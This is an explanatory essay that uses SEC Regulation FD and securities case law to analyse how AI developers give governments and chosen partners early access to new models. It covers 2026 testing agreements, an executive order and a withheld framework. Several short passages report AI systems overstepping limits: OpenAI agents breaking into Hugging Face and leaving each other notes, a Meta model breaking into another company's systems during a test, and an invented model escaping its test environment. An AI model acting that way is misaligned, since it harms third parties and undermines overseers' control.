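# Regulation FD and the staggered disclosure of new AI models

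## What Regulation FD forbids, and why it was adopted

Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure) is a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The rule took effect on 23 October 2000 and forbids public companies from giving important unpublished information to stock analysts, fund managers and other favoured investors before the public, a practice called selective disclosure.

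Developers of the most capable AI models now face a comparable choice, because they brief governments, give models to state testing bodies and let chosen companies use a model before its general release. The SEC did not write its rule to settle whether a developer may tell a government or a chosen company about a new model before it tells everyone, and most such briefings would fall outside the rule. But in 1999 and 2000 the agency had to decide, despite organised opposition, who may hear news first, what sort of news the rule should cover and how soon everyone else must have it.

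### Selective disclosure in the 1990s

Under American securities law, an issuer, meaning a company whose securities the public holds and which must report to the SEC, files periodic reports and must report certain events soon after they occur. Otherwise it largely chooses when to announce important developments. *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading*, the SEC's December 1999 proposal for the rule, described how issuers in the 1990s often chose their audience as well. Some held conference calls that only analysts and large investors could join. In other cases an executive telephoned an analyst. These calls were commonly about the coming quarter's earnings or sales, figures that reliably move a share price.

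One such case became public while the SEC was preparing its proposal. Press reports citing unnamed sources said that on 8 October 1999 an executive of the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch warned Todd Slater, an analyst at the investment bank Lazard Freres, that third-quarter sales were sluggish. The company told the public five days later. Its shares then lost about a third of their value, more than $1 billion, as the trade publication Chief Marketer reported, and investors who had bought during those five days filed ten class actions. The SEC opened an informal inquiry and the company put its head of investor relations on leave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abercrombie Reveals SEC Inquiry* (1999). Slater and Lazard declined to comment.

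Selective disclosure happened in private, so its frequency is hard to establish. In a 1998 survey by the National Investor Relations Institute, a professional body for people who handle companies' dealings with shareholders, 26% of responding companies admitted to some selective disclosure. The figure was higher in 1995, so the practice may already have been declining. The SEC also relied on a 1999 study of conference calls by the accounting researchers Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Douglas Skinner, which found that trading volume, average trade size and price volatility all rose during and just after the calls. The researchers concluded that large investors were trading on information from the calls before the rest of the market had it.

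### Why insider-trading law did not clearly reach it

In the late 1960s and 1970s, courts appeared to require that traders have equal access to corporate information. A company that privately gave an analyst important news therefore risked liability, although it could still share minor details. One judge compared conversations between companies and analysts to a "fencing match conducted on a tightrope." The Supreme Court took a different view in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), holding that merely possessing unpublished information does not oblige a trader to reveal it or stay out of the market. That duty comes from a relationship of trust with the people on the other side of the trade.

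Three years later, in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to an analyst. According to the opinion, a former officer of Equity Funding of America, which mainly sold life insurance and mutual funds, told Raymond Dirks in March 1973 that fraud had vastly inflated the company's assets. Dirks analysed insurance shares for institutional investors at a New York brokerage. He interviewed employees, some of whom confirmed the story, and urged the Wall Street Journal to publish it, but its Los Angeles bureau chief declined. He also talked openly to clients, including five investment advisers who sold holdings worth more than $16 million. The share price fell from $26 to under $15 in two weeks, before the New York Stock Exchange halted trading. The SEC gave Dirks some credit for exposing the fraud, but censured him for spreading the tip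 to people who traded on it.

The Court reversed the censure by six votes to three. It held that someone who receives inside information may trade on it unless the insider breached his duty to the shareholders by passing it on and the recipient knew, or should have known, that he had. Whether the insider breached that duty depends on whether he benefited personally. He benefits if he receives money, a favour in return, or a reputation that will turn into future earnings, or if he gives the information to a relative or friend who trades. Dirks's source wanted to expose a fraud and gained nothing, so he had breached no duty and Dirks had inherited none.

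Under the SEC's theory, anyone who knowingly receives inside information must publish it or refrain from trading. The U.S. Supreme Court worried that this could discourage analysts from questioning company officers, even though their research benefits the whole market. The Court added that the kind of information analysts gather cannot, by its nature, reach all shareholders at the same moment.

That left it unclear whether an ordinary earnings warning to an analyst was illegal. An executive who phones a friendly analyst usually takes no money for it, so prosecutors must find some other personal gain. The SEC tried this with Phillip Stevens, the former chairman of Ultrasystems, a Californian engineering company that had publicly predicted strong profits in February 1987. The SEC alleged that on 14 May Stevens telephoned several analysts with bad news about the first quarter, and that their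 clients sold a day before the public announcement. He had neither traded nor received a payment, so the agency argued that he had made the calls to protect his reputation with the analysts. He settled in 1991 for $126,455, the losses the clients had avoided, without admitting or denying the charge. Lawyers on both sides knew of no earlier case like it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Says Executive Who Gave Analysts Data Broke the Law*. Because Stevens settled, no court ruled on the theory. When the Abercrombie story appeared eight years later, the SEC's deputy general counsel, Meyer Eisenberg, said the agency still brought few such cases because it had to show that an insider had profited financially or "reputationally", according to a Bloomberg News report in the Los Angeles Times.

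In 1999 the SEC proposed a rule that avoided the obstacle of *Dirks* without trying to change the decision. The SEC relied on its power to make issuers report to the public, rather than on its earlier theory that selective disclosure was a kind of fraud. The new duty therefore fell on the company making the disclosure, whatever its motive. An analyst who trades on the information is still subject to insider-trading law as the Supreme Court left it.

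### The SEC's reasons

The SEC adopted the rule on 10 August 2000 and explained its reasons in a release with the same title as the proposal, *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000). Its first concern was investor confidence. The SEC argued that people who see a share price move sharply, and learn why only afterwards, will doubt that they are trading on equal terms with insiders and may stop investing. It had little data to test this prediction, and had conceded in the proposal that it lacked the information to quantify the rule's benefits. Its best evidence was that many individual investors said they felt this way.

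The SEC also adopted the rule because selective disclosure resembled insider tipping. When an insider tips off a friend, or a company tips off an analyst, a few people gain an edge from whom they know. The SEC judged the economic effects to be essentially the same, yet the law could punish the insider's tip severely and hardly touched the company's. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, objected to news that arrives through "favored access rather than by acumen, insight, or diligence" (*Opening Statement of Chairman Arthur Levitt*, 2000), not to unequal knowledge as such. The rule still allows an analyst who works harder than his rivals to know more than they do.

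The SEC also worried that managers could use selective disclosure to reward analysts who wrote favorably about them and withhold information from those who did not. Managers might even delay a public announcement so they could share the news privately first. In a survey of large American companies that the SEC cited in its proposal, nearly a third of the 272 respondents said they would reduce communication and access after an analyst advised clients to sell. A count of 27,700 analysts' reports in October 1999 found that nearly 70% recommended buying and just under 1% recommended selling. The count is weaker evidence than the survey because analysts had another reason to be favorable. Their employers wanted investment-banking business from the same companies. The concern about rewarding favorable coverage applies to AI more easily than the SEC's other reasons because it does not depend on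 share prices. A developer could reward evaluators and customers who speak well of it with early access to a model, which would give critics a reason to keep quiet.

The last reason for adopting the rule was technological change. A generation earlier, companies could not easily address all their investors at once, so they relied on analysts to pass on news. By 1999 a company could webcast a meeting, open a listen-only telephone line or post a document on its website, and the SEC concluded that technological limits no longer excused selective disclosure. The Supreme Court's 1983 remark that such information cannot reach everyone at once was out of date by then. This argument applies only partly to AI models. A developer can publish a description of a new model as cheaply as a company can publish its earnings, but letting everyone use the model may create dangers that publishing earnings does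 not.

### What the SEC narrowed

The proposal drew nearly 6,000 comment letters. The great majority came from individual investors, who almost uniformly urged the SEC to adopt it. Many were surprised to learn that the law did not already forbid selective disclosure. Securities firms, issuers and lawyers mostly agreed that selective disclosure of important news was wrong, but many of them disliked the proposed remedy.

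Some critics argued that the rule was unnecessary because companies were already opening their conference calls, and a February 2000 survey showed that most respondents did so for at least some calls. The SEC replied that the leaks reported in the press had all occurred after it began drawing public attention to the problem, a few of them after it had proposed the rule. Others wanted the SEC to pursue the worst offenders under insider-trading law instead. It answered that critics had often accused it of making new law through enforcement, and that a rule open to public comment was the more careful course. The strongest objection was that the rule would have a "chilling effect" on executives, who would stop talking informally to outsiders if they could not judge on the spot whether a fact was important, and that the public would end up with less information.

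The SEC made several changes to meet this fear, and the most important narrowed the audience the rule covers. The draft had covered disclosure to anyone outside the company except people who owed it a duty of confidence or had promised to keep the news confidential. Companies pointed out that they talk every day to customers, suppliers, strategic partners and regulators, and media organisations asked the SEC to leave the press out. The final rule covers only disclosure to people likely to trade on the news or to advise others on trading. This change matters to anyone who wants to borrow from the rule. A company that briefed a government agency without a promise of confidence would have had to give the public the same news at once under the draft, but has no such duty under the final rule.

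The SEC also narrowed the rule's coverage from any authorised employee or agent to senior officials and those who regularly deal with market professionals or shareholders. It made clear that a company breaks the rule only if its people knew, or were reckless in not knowing, that the information was both important and unpublished. It barred investors from suing for fraud solely because a company had failed to make a disclosure the rule required. It also exempted foreign companies and governments.

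The SEC adopted the rule by a vote of three to one, according to the SEC Historical Society's *20th Anniversary of Regulation Fair Disclosure* (2020). The dissenter, Laura Unger, told a congressional subcommittee the following May that she had objected to the rule's breadth. In the same testimony, which the SEC published, she called selective disclosure a serious problem.

### The rule in outline

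The text now in force, in the eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* (the eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations), has four elements. The rule applies whenever

1. an issuer, or a person acting on its behalf,
2. discloses material nonpublic information about the issuer or its securities
3. to a covered recipient,

and the issuer must then

4. disclose the same information to the public, simultaneously if the selective disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not.

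Information is "material", roughly, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. "Promptly" means within about a day. The rule covers disclosure to four kinds of recipient. Three are market professionals and the people associated with them: brokers and dealers; investment advisers and large institutional managers; and investment companies, including hedge funds. The fourth is any holder of the company's securities who could foreseeably trade on the news. A company may still tell any of these people early if they owe it a duty of confidence or expressly agree to keep the information to themselves.

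Under the eCFR's *Definitions*, an employee who leaks information in breach of a duty to the company is not acting on its behalf. The company is therefore not liable for the leak under Regulation FD, and the leak falls under insider-trading law instead.

The Abercrombie case shows what Regulation FD changed. The forecast was plainly important and unpublished, and an analyst at a brokerage is a covered recipient. If the press reports were right, the executive was senior or regularly dealt with analysts, and he understood what he was disclosing, the company would have had to announce the forecast publicly at the same moment. The SEC would not have needed to ask what he gained. Regulation FD would not have covered the Equity Funding disclosure, because Dirks's source had already left the company and did not speak for it. That disclosure also fell outside insider-trading law as it stood in 1983.

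Regulation FD governs the timing of disclosure and does not require a company to reveal anything it has told no one, although other rules may. When an issuer chooses to disclose important news, the SEC explained, it must do so "broadly to the investing public, not selectively to a favored few." Had Abercrombie kept its forecast to itself until the public announcement, investors who bought in those five days would have paid the same inflated price. The rule would not have helped them, because it equalizes access to information among outsiders, not between outsiders and the company.

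### From earnings to AI models

The text of the rule does not cover most early briefings about AI models. A developer that has no publicly held securities and no duty to report to the SEC is not an issuer. A listed developer is an issuer, but the SEC did not have in mind disclosures to a government agency that tests the developer's model, or to a customer or partner that receives the model in the ordinary course of business. The SEC drew those lines to protect people who trade securities. Someone judging the early release of an AI model also has to consider others, including the competitors of a company with early access and the public exposed to the model's risks.

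The elements of the rule are still useful as a way of taking such a release apart. They lead to these questions:

1. What did the developer share, with whom, and at what moment?
2. Was it important enough for the order of telling to matter?
3. Does the recipient oversee the developer, or can it profit from hearing first?
4. What justifies the head start, meaning the time between the recipient's access and the public's, and how long should it last?
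5. How did the developer choose its early recipients, and what did they promise in return?
6. When did the public learn of the model, through which channel, and in how much detail?
7. Who can check that events followed the stated order, and what happens if they did not?

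## Recording who is told what, and when

An assessor needs the dates before answering any of these questions about a real release. In the Abercrombie affair, outsiders learned the date of the call to the analyst only because unnamed people talked to reporters. A developer that releases an AI model in stages informs many more recipients over weeks or months, and nobody can reliably reconstruct the order in which they were told unless someone records it at the time.

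Each entry in such a record should list what the developer shared, who received it and on what terms, the date and hour they received it, and when the public got the same thing. The difference between the two times is the recipient's head start. The hour matters because even a one-day lead can be worth money, as it was for the analysts' clients in the Stevens case.

### What a developer can share

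A developer can begin by telling someone that a model exists, or that it is training one. This reveals little about the model, but it lets a software company start checking its products for weaknesses sooner and lets a rival change its release plans. Test results reveal more because they show what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Results can also pass from a government to the developer, since a government that tests a model may find out things the developer did not know.

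The timeline of a safety incident may start long before a model's release. In August 2026 two OpenAI researchers explained at a security conference how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. In the same week as the conference, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. An outside firm, Irregular, had misconfigured the test, which let the model reach the internet. A full record of that incident would give the dates when Irregular, Meta, the company whose systems the model changed and the public each learned of it.

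Early access means using the model itself before its general release. Flaws that someone finds by using the model need a separate entry, because they are usually in someone else's software. The maker of that software has to hear about a flaw first, or attackers may exploit it before a patch exists. How long the repair takes does not depend on the model's release date.

### Why access differs from information

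Regulation FD deals only with information. A company that has told one analyst its sales forecast can restore equality by publishing it. Early access to a model gives the recipient a working tool as well as information, so publishing the information does not restore equality.

A bank that gets a powerful model two weeks before its competitors can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its systems, or to build a product that they cannot yet build. The bank can keep benefiting from those repairs and that product after everyone else gets the model, whereas an investor's advantage from an early forecast largely ends when the market learns the forecast. The developer may also be unable to end the inequality at once, because general release may be dangerous. It can still disclose that some organizations have access, and since when.

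Anyone who uses a model also learns what it can do, so a single grant of access may need two entries, one for the model and one for what the recipient learns about it.

Access to a model is in one respect easier to control than information, because a developer can cut off access but cannot make an analyst forget a forecast. On 12 June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Mythos 5 came back first for an undisclosed set of "trusted partners", and the bureau lifted its controls on 30 June. This chronology comes from Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the brief of an advocacy group that is suing the government for records. Users kept whatever they had learned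 from the models before the suspension.

Recording only that someone had "access" is also too coarse, because recipients may get different versions. Government testers often receive a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that they can measure what it would do without them. That version is not normally released to the public.

### The testing agreements of 2024 and 2026

In the United States, regular government access to unreleased models began with agreements between individual companies and the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements, which became public in August 2024 and gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about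 the testing, and other leading developers had no such agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI has since renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers with which it has testing agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the developers had not yet released. The government still had a head start on those models, with no end date. Evaluators from across government may take part, and a taskforce of experts from several agencies, called TRAINS, gives regular feedback, so an entry that reads "CAISI"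 may stand for many recipients. Some of the testing can take place in classified settings.

The announcement is useful to someone compiling a dated record mainly for the names of the companies. It does not identify the models or give a start date, duration or result for any of the 40 evaluations. There may be good reasons to keep the results of national-security tests private, but they apply less obviously to the dates.

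### Executive Order 14409

Four weeks later the president set up a more formal sequence. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, he had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, and signed a revised version on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), governs the release of the most capable models.

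Section 3(a) creates the category of "covered frontier model". It requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer can thus learn that its model has crossed the threshold while the public knows neither the threshold nor that anyone has applied it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to judge models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

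Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework that should let developers do three things. They can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered, which amounts to giving notice that the model exists. They can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model "to other trusted partners". And they can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

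The 30 days therefore end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Many accounts, including Nolan's, shorten this to 30 days before release, which leaves out the partners' stage. The order sets no limit on how long that stage may last, which also makes a change the industry had sought less significant. The May draft had allowed the government 90 days, some in the industry had wanted 14, and BGR called the final 30 a minor win for technology companies. But if the partners then had the model for 60 days before its public release, the government would still have it 90 days before the public.

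Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Section 5(c) provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer can therefore decline to take part, and a hospital or software company left off the partner list cannot use the order as grounds to sue. Regulation FD, by contrast, binds every issuer, and the SEC can enforce it.

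The White House and its critics disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. In a statement quoted by PBS, the White House denied that it was overseeing all new models and said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Adam Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the title of his article for the legal publication Lawfare (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). Section 3(c) supports the White House's position. The export-control directive to Anthropic, issued ten days after the president signed the order, is evidence for the critics' view, since a developer that has watched the government halt a competitor's models in ninety minutes has a reason to volunteer. However, the bureau used a different legal power for that directive, and the order itself gives the government no means of stopping a release.

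The order also provides for other recipients. Section 2(c) directs the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks to obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Section 2(d) sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry find and check software flaws and coordinate the patches. The administration launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. Because the clearinghouse handles flaws rather than models, each flaw that passes through it needs its own line in the record.

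### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies until 1 August to design the framework, and they met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials took invited companies through the finished document at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would give details only to companies taking part in the process.

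What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from people briefed on those meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* quoted without naming them:

- A covered model is closed-source, meaning that the developer does not release the model itself for others to run, and has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national-security risks. The framework defines neither of the last two terms clearly.
- Open models fall outside it, and nothing in the framework restricts them once developers have released them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, separately reported the exemption.
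- During the 30-day review the models sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- "Employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible.

The line about employees is ambiguous. Nolan took it to mean that the developer's own staff could make only limited use of the model while the government examined it. That would be a considerable restriction, because companies often use a model internally before anyone outside has it. But the order also requires safeguards against insider risk when the government has a model, so the line could equally mean a limit on government employees. The record would differ between the two readings, because the developer's staff would lose some of their lead over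 everyone else during the review only if Nolan's is right.

A near-final version is a better guide than an early one to what the public will get, but testing it leaves the developer less time to change the model if the testers find a problem. Here again, the record should identify the version tested, because a test of one version is weak evidence about another.

The framework's secrecy soon became a matter of dispute. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so observers had expected to read it. An official told Axios that the absence of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" a document to everyone. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September more than two dozen organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House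 to publish it. They argued that secrecy could entrench the strongest developers by leaving open-source companies uninformed. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it.

Protect Democracy had by then tried to get government records under the Freedom of Information Act. It filed its request on 7 August and on 1 September sued the White House offices for cyber and science policy and the Commerce and Treasury departments (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to hand over the key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

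The refusal, dated 30 October, came with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Among other grounds, the government invoked the national security exemption, which protects only properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the government classified the document later or the official was speaking imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the matter. Judging by press coverage, the framework was still unpublished at the start of December 2026.

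### A worked timetable

In this invented example, a developer plans to release a covered model to the public on 14 April 2027. It tells the government on 8 February that the model exists, and hands over a copy without safeguards on 1 March. On 10 March the model escapes from a test environment, and the developer reports this to the government two days later. On 31 March, the full 30 days after handing over the copy, the developer gives chosen partners a safeguarded version and its own test results, and publicly announces that the model exists. On 5 April a partner uses the model to find a flaw in another company's software. The partner tells that company on 6 April, and the flaw and its patch become public on 6 May. The developer describes the escape publicly on 28 April.

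| What the recipient got | Recipient | Date received | Date public | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model exists | Government | 8 February | 31 March | 51 days |
| Access, without safeguards | Government | 1 March | 14 April | 44 days |
| Report of the escape | Government | 12 March | 28 April | 47 days |
| Test results | Trusted partners | 31 March | 14 April | 14 days |
| Access, with safeguards | Trusted partners | 31 March | 14 April | 14 days |
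| Report of the software flaw | Maker of the software | 6 April | 6 May | 30 days |

The government gets access 30 days before the partners, who get it 14 days before the public, so the government is 44 days ahead of the public. Anyone who relied on the phrase "30 days before release" would have undercounted that lead by two weeks. The 44-day figure also slightly understates the government's advantage, because it counts to the date when the public gets a safeguarded model, and the public never gets the version the government tested.

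On release day, two of the six head starts have not ended. Customers who begin using the model on 14 April do not yet know that it escaped from a test environment in March, but the government has known for a month. Without the table, nobody would know about this delay, though the table does not show whether the developer can justify it. The flaw stays private for 30 days because the software's maker needs time to write a patch. Dates alone do not show that the second delay protects people and the first may not, so the record also needs a column for the reason.

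The length of a head start also depends on whom it is measured against. A bank among the partners has a 14-day lead over a competing bank that the developer did not choose, but no lead over the other partners. If the developer adds a second group of partners on 7 April, that group gets access 7 days after the first group and 7 days before the public. A single figure for "early access" would not show these differences.

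### What the record usually lacks

The same table is hard to fill in for real models in 2026 because dates are missing. According to Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, after it had emerged that OpenAI had worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Forlini gives no date for Google's handover, so the government's lead time can't be calculated. For Mythos 5, we can calculate at least an upper limit. The trusted partners regained access at some point after 12 June, and the export controls ended on 30 June, so the government's restrictions gave them a lead of less than 18 days over other customers.

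Recipients' names are often missing as well. Protect Democracy complained in September that the government had not published the names of trusted partners or the criteria for choosing them. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could qualify. Even a published name may not show who has access, since a company with 100,000 employees might give the model to three of them or to all of them. The framework reportedly requires access logs, which would show who had access during the government review, but Axios' account does not say that partners must keep them too.

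The developer's record seldom includes people who got the information second-hand. A tester may brief another agency, or a partner may show results to a contractor, and the developer will have no record of it unless the terms of access require each recipient to keep its own list. Auditors will soon receive this kind of information too. At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a commitment with the White House that centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

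The government's files contain part of the missing record. The index that Bot Mutiny summarised includes 28 records, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Nearly all are emails to AI developers. Every name is blacked out, but the dates show that the government was clearing recipients before it had finished writing the rules. The first record is more than a month older than the framework under which the government was supposed to help choose partners.

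The government's stated reason for withholding those records is that the names come from confidential customer lists that the developers submitted. That reason does not apply to everything in a dated record. A developer could publish an entry such as "twelve operators of critical infrastructure, safeguarded version, access from 31 March" without identifying any customer, and an outsider could work out the head start from it.

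## Deciding whether the information is important enough

Most entries in a dated record of a model's release do not matter. For example, nobody is worse off if a government learns a model's name a week before the public does. Securities lawyers identify the facts that matter with a test called materiality. Regulation FD does not define the term because the SEC adopted it from case law, chiefly two Supreme Court decisions.

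### The reasonable investor

*TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) concerned a shareholders' vote on selling a company to its largest shareholder. Northway, another shareholder, complained that the papers for the vote left out facts about the buyer's influence. A lower court had ruled that a company must disclose whatever a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court feared that this standard was so low that managers would bury shareholders in trivia to protect themselves. It held that a fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important, meaning that the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

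The same fact can therefore be material one month and not the next. Investors learn little from a private remark that a developer is training a larger model if its chip orders and job advertisements have already led them to expect one. They would learn much more if they believed the company had given up on building one.

An unreleased model is also harder to assess because it may never be released. The Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, an industrial company, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, although it was in talks with Combustion Engineering, which then bought it. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court held instead that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both how likely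 it is and how much it would matter to the company. Evidence of likelihood includes board resolutions and instructions to bankers. For an AI model, comparable evidence would be a finished training run, a copy given to government testers or a scheduled launch date.

Suppose a developer is testing a model that finds and repairs software flaws, and its release would cut the value of a listed security company by 8%. Investors have heard rumours and put the chance of release this year at 10%, so the share price already reflects a fall of 0.8%. The developer then tells a stock analyst that the tests went well and that the chance is really 60%, which would justify a fall of 4.8%. The private news therefore justifies a further fall of 4% of the company's value before the rumours, or $2 billion if that value was $50 billion.

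The release might also add 1% to the value of the company that supplies the developer's chips. The same news is then worth half a percent to the supplier's shares. Many shares move more than that on an ordinary day, and few investors would change their minds over it. A 5% chance of losing half the company's value counts for more than a 90% chance of losing 2%, so an unlikely event can outweigh a likely one.

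The Court set no figure at which a fact becomes material, and executives are not expected to do the arithmetic during a telephone call. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows that the assessment of materiality changes as a release approaches. In the hypothetical timetable above, an April launch was much less certain on 8 February, when the government heard of the model, than on 31 March, when the partners received it. An assessor should therefore judge importance separately for each entry in the timetable.

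Regulation FD covers only information about the issuer or its own securities. A developer that tips off an analyst about a model is therefore answerable under the rule for the effect on its own shares, not on the security company's. Insider-trading law may also cover trades in other companies' securities. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, a federal jury in 2024 found a drug company's employee liable for buying options in a similar company after he learned that his own employer was about to be sold. By that reasoning, an AI developer's employee who bet against a security company before a launch could face the same charge.

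### Why the SEC refused to write a list

Some critics who had warned the SEC of a chilling effect wanted a numerical threshold or a closed list of subjects. The agency responded with a passage from *Basic*, in which the Court conceded that a bright-line rule is easier to follow but said that a test treating any single fact as always decisive must be "over- or underinclusive".

The SEC named seven kinds of news that companies should review carefully, including earnings, mergers, changes of management, and new products or discoveries. None is automatically material. The SEC used new products to explain why a list could not work, since some clearly matter to the company that makes them and others do not. An AI developer can infer that a new model deserves careful review, but it still has to judge whether that model is material.

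The test for importance is open-ended, but companies can work with it because the rule punishes only knowing or reckless conduct. Misjudging importance is reckless only if no reasonable person would have made the same mistake in the circumstances. A mistake that would be reckless in a prepared statement might be excusable in an unrehearsed answer. A company in doubt can also publish the news, since sending it to the SEC to satisfy the rule is not in itself an admission that it was material.

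The SEC was much firmer about earnings. An official who privately tells an analyst that earnings will be higher than, lower than, or even the same as forecast has probably broken the rule, even if the official only hints at it, as long as the meaning is obvious. Confirming a forecast can be material because it removes doubt. A developer that privately assures a fund manager that its flagship model is "still on track" may also break the rule if investors had begun to doubt that.

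Under the mosaic principle, a company may give an analyst a minor fact even if, without the company's knowledge, that fact helps the analyst piece together material information. For example, an analyst might notice that a developer has stopped taking orders for an old model, hired launch staff and rented more computing capacity, and conclude that a new model is weeks away. The SEC wanted to allow this kind of analysis. But a company cannot make important news unimportant by breaking it into pieces, so the developer may not reveal its launch date to an analyst through a series of hints.

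### Which AI developers the rule binds

Regulation FD applies to AI developers that are listed or belong to a listed company. It has long covered Microsoft, Meta and, through Alphabet, Google DeepMind. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that SpaceX owns xAI, and SpaceX went public in June 2026, so the regulation has covered xAI since then.

Anthropic came under Regulation FD in November. It had confidentially submitted draft papers for a share sale on 1 June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and filed them publicly on 26 October, but neither step made it an issuer. A company going public takes on reporting duties when its registration takes effect, shortly before trading starts. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record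 IPO* (2026).

OpenAI remains outside Regulation FD. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that it too had filed a draft by June. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview on 11 September, saying that "given everything happening with safety" the timing would be ill-advised (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI can therefore still tell an analyst privately when its next model will appear without breaking the rule, even if the news would move the shares of half a dozen listed companies.

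On Anthropic's first day of trading, the brokerage Needham began advising clients to buy the shares and staff became free to sell 10% of their holdings, according to *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* (Dina, 2026). If an executive had mentioned an unannounced launch date to a Needham analyst in July, before trading began, Regulation FD would not have applied. Now the company would have to publish the date at once if it was material and the analyst had not promised to keep it confidential. Employees who know test results and launch dates can also now sell shares, and insider-trading law covers those sales.

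How often such news will be material depends on the company. The same model matters more to investors in Anthropic, whose business is selling models, than to investors in Alphabet, which also has a search engine, or SpaceX, which also launches rockets. Share prices may not settle the question soon. CBS News reported that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and were near $95 by mid-afternoon, a drop of about 15%. The effect of one modest piece of news would be hard to see among swings of that size.

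According to Anthropic's *Announcements* page, the company released its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models on 9 November and began its roadshow, the round of presentations to prospective shareholders, the next day. That order is reassuring, whatever the reason for it, because investors at the presentations could ask about models that the public had already seen.

### Model news that moved share prices

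Security companies' shares have reacted to AI announcements about another company's product. On 23 February 2026, shares in CrowdStrike, Zscaler and SentinelOne dipped after Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, which scans software for weaknesses and suggests repairs. Investors were pricing in what the tool might become, since, as Quinn points out in *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*, it was available only as a limited research preview.

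The case a month later is clearer because the news was not yet public. An unsecured data store exposed details of Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, and Fortune reported them. By 15:15 GMT on 27 March, shares in CrowdStrike were down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, Zscaler 5.6% and Tenable 8.3%, according to ShareCompare (2026). These figures are not adjusted for the movement of the whole market, so some of the fall may have had other causes. But several companies in the same line of business fell on the day the report circulated, all by far more than the half percent in the invented supplier example.

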